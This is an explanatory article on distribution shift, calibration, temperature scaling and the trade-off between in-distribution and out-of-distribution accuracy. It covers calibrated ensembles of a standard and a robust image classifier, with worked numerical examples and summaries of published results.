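# Calibrated ensembles and the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

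## Distribution shift, calibration and ensembles: the basic ideas

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy on other examples held out of training. That measurement is a good guide to later use only if the later inputs resemble these examples, and often they don't. Some training techniques make a classifier more accurate when its inputs change, but they can reduce its accuracy on inputs of the original kind. The developer then has two models, one better on the original kind of input and the other better on changed inputs. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, proposed using both. Their "ID-calibrated ensemble" corrects the probabilities that each model assigns to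 the classes and then averages the corrected probabilities across the two models.

### In and out of distribution

Statisticians treat a data set as a sample from a distribution, which describes how likely each pair of input x and label y is. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A distribution shift is a change from the training distribution to a different one.

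Wildlife photography gives an example of distribution shift. Ecologists set up camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes, and use classifiers to sort the pictures by species. They usually train a classifier on pictures from existing cameras and then run it on pictures from new ones. Each camera stays in one place, and *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes how the light, colours, camera angle, background, vegetation and mix of animals differ between sites. A coyote should get the same label at any site, but the photographs from a new site come from a different distribution than the training photographs.

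Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) turned this into a test in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They trained on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, used pictures from odd days at the same locations as ID test data, and took their OOD test data from nine other locations. The ID test pictures are also new to the model, but they come from locations it saw in training. All the cameras were in the American Southwest, which kept the list of species the same.

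The literature also uses "OOD" for inputs that belong to none of the classes. Here it means a changed distribution over the same labels unless stated otherwise. The camera-trap problem has persisted through several generations of models. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) describes large losses of accuracy when models built on big pretrained networks move from African to American cameras. But the species may also differ between continents, which is a harder problem than a new background.

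Write f for a model and pred(f(x)) for the label it predicts on input x. Its two error rates are

Err_id(f) = the probability that pred(f(x)) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from the ID distribution,

Err_ood(f) = the same probability when (x, y) comes from the OOD distribution.

Accuracy is one minus error.

A good classifier can fail at a new site if it relies on the background of an image. Beery and colleagues show a commercial recognition service that labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture correctly but missed cows on a beach. In such a case, grass is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Developers train or fully fine-tune a standard model for the lowest average loss on ID data, so the model will use grass if that helps. A robust model comes from a procedure meant to keep accuracy under shift, such as one that removes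 background features. A pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned for the task can also serve as a robust model. But grass does help identify cows in pastures, so a model that ignores it loses some ID accuracy. This is the simplest explanation of why ID and OOD accuracy can conflict.

### Natural and constructed shifts

Researchers separate real-world distribution shifts from artificial ones in different ways. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness, for example by adding noise or simulated fog. Koh and colleagues instead want shifts that arise when people deploy a model. They count some collections of unmodified images among the induced shifts because a researcher chose an artificial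 split, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs.

The disagreement affects how to interpret the evidence. BREEDS is a family of data sets in which the training and test images show different subtypes of the same class, such as black and sloth bears in training and brown and polar bears in the test. Koh and colleagues list it with the induced shifts, but Kumar and colleagues call it natural, which it is by the pixel criterion.

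Kumar and colleagues reserve the other category for shifts built to make a spurious feature mislead the model. In Waterbirds, an image data set with artificially paired backgrounds, waterbirds mostly appear over water in training, and the OOD data reverse the pairing. This category includes anticorrelated shifts, in which the spurious feature indicates the wrong label in the OOD data. Researchers produced one without editing the inputs by splitting a collection of online comments so that mentions of a Christian identity were associated with harmless comments in the ID part and toxic ones in the OOD part. Below, "constructed" covers both altering inputs and selecting them to reverse a correlation.

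### From logits to probabilities

A neural network classifier does not produce a label directly. For each input it computes one score per class, and these scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total. With K classes and logits z₁, …, z_K,

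softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a model gives a photograph the logits 2 for fox, 1 for coyote and 0 for bobcat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts fox, which has the highest logit and therefore the highest probability. That probability, 0.67, is the model's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

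### Calibration

Nothing in the softmax formula makes 0.67 mean that such predictions are right 67% of the time. Calibration is the property that it does. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as follows, with Ŷ the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence:

Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

When a model is calibrated, 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower.

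This definition covers only the top class. In their proofs, Kumar and colleagues use a stricter one, joint calibration, which requires Pr(y | f(x)) = softmax(f(x))_y for every class y. Of all the photographs to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for coyote and 0.1 for bobcat, 60% must be foxes, 30% coyotes and 10% bobcats. If 60% were foxes but the rest were all bobcats, these predictions would satisfy the first definition but not the second. Both definitions depend on the distribution of the data, so the same model can be calibrated on one distribution and badly miscalibrated on another.

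The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where n is the number of predictions and Bₘ is the m-th bin. Here are ten invented predictions in bins of width 0.2 (the two lowest bins are empty).

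| Bin | Confidence and outcome of each prediction | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 wrong, 0.55 right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65 right, 0.70 wrong, 0.70 wrong, 0.75 right | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85 right, 0.90 right, 0.90 right, 0.95 wrong | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The bins hold 2, 4 and 4 of the ten predictions, so ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14. The model is right 60% of the time, and its mean confidence is 74%.

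That figure depends on the bins. With bins of width 0.1 and boundary values placed in the lower bin, the same ten predictions give an ECE of 0.35, because several bins now hold a single prediction, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, name the choice of bins and the sensitivity to small test sets as the measure's main weakness. Small differences in ECE between two models deserve little weight, especially if the test set is small.

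Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A model that labels 95 out of 100 photographs correctly, with a confidence of 0.60 on every one, is accurate but badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.35. Another model might ignore the photograph and give fox, coyote and bobcat a probability of one third each. If the three are equally common, this model is perfectly calibrated, because it is right a third of the time whichever label it outputs, but its predictions are useless for telling the animals apart.

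### Temperature scaling

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities of those correct answers closer to 1. The network's confidence then exceeds its accuracy on new data.

The fix they favour is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting T = 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the probability of fox from 0.67 to 0.51. Setting T = 0.5 gives 4, 2 and 0, and raises it to 0.87. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so however much temperature scaling changes a single model's confidence, it doesn't change the model's predicted labels or its accuracy.

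To choose T, one minimises the average of −log(the probability given to the true label) on labelled validation data not used in training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a single value of T is best as long as the model misclassifies at least one validation example. If it misclassifies none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. A model can classify every example in a small validation set correctly by luck, and choosing T this way then makes its overconfidence worse.

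Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted label. More flexible linear methods, which multiply the logits by a matrix and add offsets, can reorder the classes and so reduce accuracy. Temperature scaling is simpler, but it has to use the same T for every input. If the validation data are all ID, T is fitted to ID data and isn't guaranteed to give good calibration on other data.

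### Combining two models

An ensemble is a set of models with a rule for combining their outputs into one answer. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities. Another is to add the logits, which amounts to multiplying the models' probabilities for each class and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Both rules produce output-space ensembles, in which the models stay separate and each has to process every input.

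The two rules can disagree. Suppose models A and B look at the same photograph.

| | Fox | Coyote | Bobcat | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | fox |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | coyote |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 | fox |
| Sum of the logits | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.11 | coyote |
| Average after dividing A's logits by 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 | coyote |

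If the probabilities are multiplied, a value near zero from either model is enough to rule out a class, so fox loses because B gives it only 0.02. Fox wins if they are averaged, because A gives it 0.90. Kumar and colleagues average probabilities in their method but add logits in their mathematical analysis, where sums are easier to handle.

The last row shows why calibration matters for ensembles. A temperature of 2 lowers A's probability for fox from 0.90 to 0.69. A alone still predicts fox, but the average now favors coyote. Temperature scaling cannot change the label a single model predicts, but it can change an ensemble's label because it alters how much each model contributes on each input. If one model is overconfident and the other is not, the overconfident one influences the average more than its accuracy warrants.

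One can also set each model's weight by hand. A weighted average is α times A's probabilities plus (1 − α) times B's, where α is the mixing coefficient. A plain average has α = 0.5. Unlike a temperature, α scales all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, however confident the model is.

A weight-space ensemble averages the weights of two networks to make a single new network. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The two networks must have the same architecture, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than one model, but its output is generally not the average of the two networks' outputs. For example, suppose a toy network with two parameters, a and b, computes a × b × x. It returns x when a = b = 1 and also when a = b = −1. Averaging these two sets of parameters gives a = b = 0, so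 the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Real networks don't necessarily fail like this, but experiments are needed to find out whether weight averaging works.

### The trade-off as two inequalities

Kumar and colleagues state the conflict between a standard model f_std and a robust model f_rob in this form:

Err_id(f_std) ≤ Err_id(f_rob) and Err_ood(f_rob) ≤ Err_ood(f_std).

The standard model makes no more errors than the robust one on ID data, and the robust model makes no more than the standard one on OOD data. For a combined model f_ens to offer the best of both, it must match or beat the better model in each place:

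Err_id(f_ens) ≤ Err_id(f_std) and Err_ood(f_ens) ≤ Err_ood(f_rob).

A rule that sent every ID input to the standard model and every OOD input to the robust one would meet both conditions with equality. But applying it requires telling ID inputs from OOD inputs, and in the setting that Kumar and colleagues study, the developer has only ID validation data for tuning and no OOD data from which to learn the difference.

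This criterion is strict. Suppose the standard model errs on 10% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and the robust model on 14% and 30%. A combined model with error rates of 11% and 31% fails both conditions, yet it can still have the lowest total error. If a share q of the inputs in use is OOD, total error is (1 − q) times the ID error plus q times the OOD error, so the combined model beats both of the others when q is between 10% and 75%. The standard model is best below 10%, and the robust model is best above 75%. Developers seldom know q in advance, so a model that meets both conditions is appealing in good part because it is at least as accurate as either original model at any value of q.

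## Studies of many models: how often the two accuracies conflict

The two inequalities above compare one standard model with one robust model. To see how common such pairs are, researchers train many classifiers on the same ID data, measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each, and plot one against the other. If the points rise, models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. A developer who picks the model with the best ID accuracy gets poor OOD accuracy if the points fall.

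### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, drew such plots from more than 3,000 models. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression to convolutional networks and transformers, and differed in size, training time and number of training examples. On a wide range of shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line.

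The trend is closest to linear when one replaces each accuracy a with its probit, Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change than going from 50% to 51%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD probits that the fitted line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
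|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, photographs from another benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2, a later re-collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
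| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (camera traps), pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The linear fit is weakest for camera traps. Networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line there than networks trained from random weights, and the line for the randomly initialized networks leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

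When the two accuracies follow a rising line, every model can lose accuracy under the shift while the order of the models stays the same. For example, if the line has a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale and passes through the origin, ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95%. When Miller and colleagues changed the hyperparameters (settings such as model size), stopped training earlier or removed training examples, the models moved along the line.

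If every available model lay exactly on such a line, the developer could choose the model with the highest ID accuracy without needing any OOD data. There would be no ID-OOD trade-off, because a model that was worse ID would also be worse OOD.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can come about in a simple case. Two classes have normally distributed inputs in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and add to μ a step of length β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

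Φ⁻¹(acc_ood) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_id) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is small, of order 1/√d, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. This result depends on Δ being independent of the models. It isn't in an anticorrelated shift, because the classifiers have learned to put weight on the feature that reverses. The last term can then be large and negative, and most negative for the models that rely on that feature most.

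Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy did not follow a clear line. Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images lowered R² to 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. In Camelyon17, the model must detect tumours in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy on this dataset had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

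### Where the relation reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) also use Camelyon17 as their main case in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started with ten networks that the benchmark's makers had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

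They then repeated the retraining with a method that produces 24 last layers at once and pushes them to differ. For each training image, the method computes how each layer's top logit would respond to small changes in the frozen features. It adds a penalty when two layers respond the same way, so the layers come to rely on different features. This gave 24,000 more models.

Among the ordinary models, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of epochs changed. This held for nearly all ten networks, although the ID accuracies covered a narrow range. The diverse models covered a wider range of ID accuracy and showed the reversal clearly. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

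Teney and colleagues also trained standard architectures on five other data sets without the diversity method, and found an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy, to differing degrees, on four. One was Waterbirds, where the shift is constructed despite the paper's title. Another came from Wild-Time, a collection of data sets with shifts over time. On both, the epoch with the best ID accuracy in a training run was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy.

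Researchers commonly keep only the model with the best ID accuracy from each training run, which hides this conflict. Suppose a run passes through a model with 93% ID and 80% OOD accuracy and ends with one at 95% and 70%. The researcher keeps the second and never sees the first. After many such runs, the models kept all have nearly the same ID accuracy, so plotting OOD against ID accuracy gives a thin vertical strip that shows no relation between the two. Teney and colleagues reproduced such a strip from their own data by keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten networks together.

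The experiments show that reversals occur on commonly used data sets. They don't measure how often, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency is hard to estimate. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge about the images beat both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these plots, so the conflict is not inherent to the task.

### Noisy labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe conditions under which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy changes from positive to negative. They first used Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell whether a handwritten digit is below five and the digit's colour is a spurious feature. They corrupted some training labels and trained each network until it fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but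 moved in opposite directions when many were.

Sanyal and colleagues tested more than 400 networks on a version of the FMoW satellite images in which region and label were correlated. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, a severe level of noise, networks that fitted every noisy label again showed an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Networks that did not fit them all still showed a positive relation, though weaker than without noise. With clean labels, the relation was positive despite the spurious correlation.

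Their explanation starts from memorisation. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features irrelevant to the class, because the relevant features point to the right label. Suppose a linear classifier gives k irrelevant features weights of size τ or more, and a shift moves those features against their weights by an average of γ or more. The classifier's score for the correct class then falls by at least γτk on average, while the random part of the change grows only as √k. As k increases, the shift becomes almost certain to turn a correct answer with a fixed margin into an error. More training data can make this worse, because at a given noise rate a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

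Label noise can produce an inverse relation between the two accuracies, but it is not necessary, because Teney and colleagues found such relations without adding any noise.

### How both findings can be true

The models that Miller and colleagues tested differ greatly in overall quality. Some were trained on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and others on all of it, and a model that has learned more about the classes usually does better on both kinds of data. Teney and colleagues trained last layers on the same frozen features, so their models differ mainly in which features they use. Shifting weight from one feature to another can raise accuracy on one kind of data and lower it on the other.

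The shifts also differ. CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2 are attempts to repeat the original data collection, so a feature that helps on the old images will probably help on the new ones. Teney and colleagues expect reversals to be more likely under larger shifts, because more features become misleading, though they call this ordering informal.

Later work supports the part about spurious features. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict OOD accuracy without OOD labels, and reports that they fail when the groups in the data come from a strong spurious correlation. On groups without such a correlation, the five methods in a follow-up test ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 (1 is a perfect ranking). *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found a rise followed by a fall across 56 models, but it studied how well models detect OOD inputs, not how accurately they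 classify them, so the result isn't directly about OOD accuracy.

These studies don't establish an overall rate of conflict, because the rate depends on which test sets researchers choose. Conflicts are rare on re-creations of existing test sets but common on test sets that reverse a correlation in the training data.

### Removing a useful feature

One way to produce a robust model is to remove a spurious feature, but this can lower ID accuracy, as an invented example shows. A model must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. The animal's shape is clear in 80% of the photographs and always identifies the animal. In the other 20%, shape gives no information, so a model that uses only shape is right half the time. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right animal in 90% of ID photographs, whether or not the shape is clear.

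A model that uses shape alone is right on 80% + 10% = 90% of ID photographs. A model that also uses the background when the shape is unclear is right on 80% + 18% = 98%. If the shift reverses the backgrounds, so that they are right only 10% of the time, the second model drops to 80% + 2% = 82% and the first stays at 90%. The second model is more accurate in-distribution and less accurate out-of-distribution because the background carried information that the shape did not.

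Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, credit that explanation to earlier work. They add another, which applies even when the spurious feature carries no extra information. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features (those that determine the target), and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

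Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in simple models. Without s, the model predicts 2z₁, and its weights have a sum of squares of 4. With s, the model can predict z₁ + s, which reduces the sum to 2. In terms of the core features, that prediction is 2z₁ + αz₂.

The true coefficient of z₂ is 2. The model without s gives it 0, and the model with s gives it α. Removing s therefore increases the error when α is between 0 and 4 and reduces it when α is outside that range. The training data contain no information about z₂, so the coefficient it gets when the model uses s may be a good or bad estimate.

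Khani and Liang also ran experiments with neural networks. In Double-MNIST they placed a second handwritten digit beside the one to be classified, and made the two digits match 90% of the time. Every network saw both images. Some networks also received the label of the second digit as an extra input, and this label was the spurious feature. After training on 1,000 labelled examples, the networks had these accuracies:

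| | All pairs | Matching digits | Different digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the second digit's label | 92.7% | 96.6% | 53.4% |
| Without the second digit's label | 92.1% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

Removing the label lowers ID accuracy by 0.6 points. If only 10% of the pairs matched and the accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would be about 58% with the label and 67% without it. The loss in ID accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, as the explanation predicts, because a larger set leaves fewer directions unseen.

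One task was to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities. Removing an extra input that marked whether the person wore earrings lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%, but raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick.

### Distorting pretrained features

A robust model can also come from changing a pretrained network less. The last layer of such a network, often called the head, turns the features computed by the earlier layers into logits. A developer can train the head alone, which is called linear probing, or train every layer, which is full fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten shifts. (This is a separate paper from the one on calibrated ensembles, with the same first author.)

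| Shift | ID, full fine-tuning | ID, last layer only | OOD, full fine-tuning | OOD, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet (sketches to other styles) | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
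| FMoW (North America to Africa and Europe) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average, counting each ID set once | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

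On average, full fine-tuning is about 2 points more accurate ID than training only the last layer, and about 7 points less accurate OOD. The trade-off appears in seven of the ten rows. Full fine-tuning is more accurate both ID and OOD for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which are close copies of the original data. Training only the last layer is more accurate on both for DomainNet, which has a fairly small training set of about 20,000 images. Without DomainNet, the average OOD gap would be 5.0 points.

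Kumar and colleagues' explanation holds in a model small enough to compute by hand. The network is f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained part and v is the head. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found the right direction, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs v = 2. The only training example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, with target 2.

Training the head alone gives v = 2 and the correct answer for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together but never changes b₂, which has no effect on the loss because x₂ is zero in the training data. Under gradient descent with very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when vb₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The network now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct for inputs like the training example and wrong for the rest. The errors occur because the head has adapted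 to a feature that changed in only one direction, and this uneven change is the distortion in the paper's title.

In the example, both methods fit the ID data perfectly. When the pretrained features are somewhat wrong, no head can fit the training data exactly. Full fine-tuning can correct the features for that data, which explains its higher ID accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues checked the explanation on real networks. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the small model, where features in the unseen direction don't move at all. A more convincing test trained the head first and then fine-tuned every layer. In the small model, training the head brings the error to zero at v = 2, so fine-tuning then changes nothing.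 In the real networks, the features moved far less than under ordinary fine-tuning, and average accuracy rose to 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, better than either method alone.

Overtraining does not fully explain the conflict, because when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test data to pick the best stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% OOD accuracy and training only the last layer reached 67.1%. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) still describes plain fine-tuning of CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, as improving ID accuracy while often reducing OOD accuracy.

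### What a correlation says about two particular models

Both tables include the shift from CIFAR-10 to STL. Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy across 456 models, but of the two models Kumar and colleagues compared, one is 5.5 points better ID and the other is 2.7 points better OOD. The results are compatible because the 456 models learned only from CIFAR-10, while the other two started from a network pretrained on different data. Miller and colleagues also found that ImageNet models applied zero-shot to CIFAR-10 fell off the line and came closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. A line fitted to one kind of model is therefore weak evidence about how two models compare when at least one is of another kind.

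Even when R² is high within one kind of model, there can be many small reversals, in which the model that is worse ID is better OOD. Suppose ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each OOD accuracy equals the ID accuracy minus a constant, plus normally distributed scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. R² is then 225/226, or 0.996. If two models' ID accuracies differ by 1 point, the difference in their OOD accuracies has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so about 24% of such pairs are reversed. With a difference of 5 points, about one pair in 5,000 is reversed. A strong correlation therefore makes a trade-off unlikely between two models from the same population with clearly different ID accuracies, but it is little evidence against one between models that are nearly tied.

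*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures to judge a robust model. Effective robustness is the model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Relative robustness is the model's OOD accuracy minus its OOD accuracy before the change meant to make it robust.

An example using the line with slope 0.7 shows why both measures are necessary. Suppose the standard model is on the line, with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy. A model on the line with 90% ID accuracy would have 81.5% OOD accuracy. A robust model with 90% ID and 85% OOD accuracy therefore has an effective robustness of 3.5 points, but it is worse than the standard model on both kinds of data, and its relative robustness is −2.5 points. If the robust model had 90% OOD accuracy instead, its effective robustness would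 be 8.5 points and its relative robustness 2.5 points, and the developer would have to choose between higher ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy.

Robustness methods don't reliably produce such a model. When Singh and colleagues trained on datasets of roughly a thousand to tens of thousands of images, the methods they tried often failed to score above zero on both measures at once.

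## How an ID-calibrated ensemble is built

In the short workshop paper *Calibrated Ensembles*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles of a standard and a robust model on six data sets. A plain average matched the standard model's ID accuracy but fell slightly below the robust model's OOD accuracy. Calibrating both models on ID data before averaging removed that shortfall. The same four researchers published the full version in 2022, with tests on fourteen distribution shifts.

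### The procedure

The method starts from two finished models, f_std and f_rob, which choose among the same K classes. It doesn't retrain either of them. It also needs labelled ID examples that neither model saw in training, and Kumar and colleagues used 500. The steps are:

1. Run both models on the validation examples and store their logits.
2. Compute each model's accuracy on these examples.
3. For each model, find the temperature T at which its mean confidence equals its accuracy.
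4. For a new input, divide each model's logits by that model's temperature and apply softmax.
5. Average the two sets of probabilities and predict the class with the highest average.

For n validation inputs x₁, …, x_n, the mean confidence of a model f at temperature T is

conf_id(f, T) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ softmax(f(xᵢ)/T)ⱼ.

Step 3 chooses T_std and T_rob so that

conf_id(f_std, T_std) ≈ 1 − Err_id(f_std) and conf_id(f_rob, T_rob) ≈ 1 − Err_id(f_rob),

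with both error rates measured on the validation examples. The ensemble's probabilities are then

p_ens(x) = ½ softmax(f_std(x)/T_std) + ½ softmax(f_rob(x)/T_rob).

Kumar and colleagues write the output as the logarithm of the sum of the two softmax terms, without the factors of one half. The logarithm turns the sum back into logits, and a later softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so they are the same as with averaging. They average probabilities because they found this slightly more reliable on OOD data than adding logits. Both models have equal weight on every input, so there is no mixing coefficient to choose.

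A binary search finds each temperature T. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proves that raising T always lowers the mean confidence, so comparing confidence with accuracy shows which way to adjust T. The search tests the midpoint of an interval, keeps the upper half if the mean confidence is higher than the accuracy and the lower half if it is lower, and repeats.

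Suppose a two-class model labels three of four validation examples correctly, and the gaps between its higher and lower logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its confidence on each example is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the mean confidence is 0.89, well above the accuracy of 0.75. The search below starts from the interval 0.5 to 3, which Luo and colleagues used because the best temperatures in their experiments always seemed to fall inside it.

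| Interval for T | Midpoint | Mean confidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 | 1.75 | 0.788 | keep the upper half |
| 1.75 to 3 | 2.375 | 0.731 | keep the lower half |
| 1.75 to 2.375 | 2.063 | 0.757 | keep the upper half |
| 2.063 to 2.375 | 2.219 | 0.744 | keep the lower half |
| 2.063 to 2.219 | 2.141 | 0.750 | stop |

Mean confidence approaches 1 as T falls towards zero, and 1/K as T grows. If a model labels every validation example correctly, no temperature makes its mean confidence equal its accuracy, so the search ends at the lower limit of its interval. Fitting T on training examples would often cause this failure, because large networks can label nearly all of them correctly.

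### Why the scale of the logits matters

Suppose that on some input the standard model gives class A a probability of 0.8 and class B 0.2, while the robust model gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. The average is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so the ensemble predicts B.

If all the standard model's logits are tripled, its odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A become 4³ = 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. The average for A rises to about 0.54, so the ensemble now predicts A. Changing the scale of the logits has reversed the ensemble's prediction without changing the standard model's own labels or accuracy.

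Such differences in scale occur in practice because the two models are trained differently and may be overconfident to different degrees. Before calibration, Kumar and colleagues measured an ECE of 10.9% for the standard model and 2.8% for the robust one on ID test images from the iWildCam camera traps.

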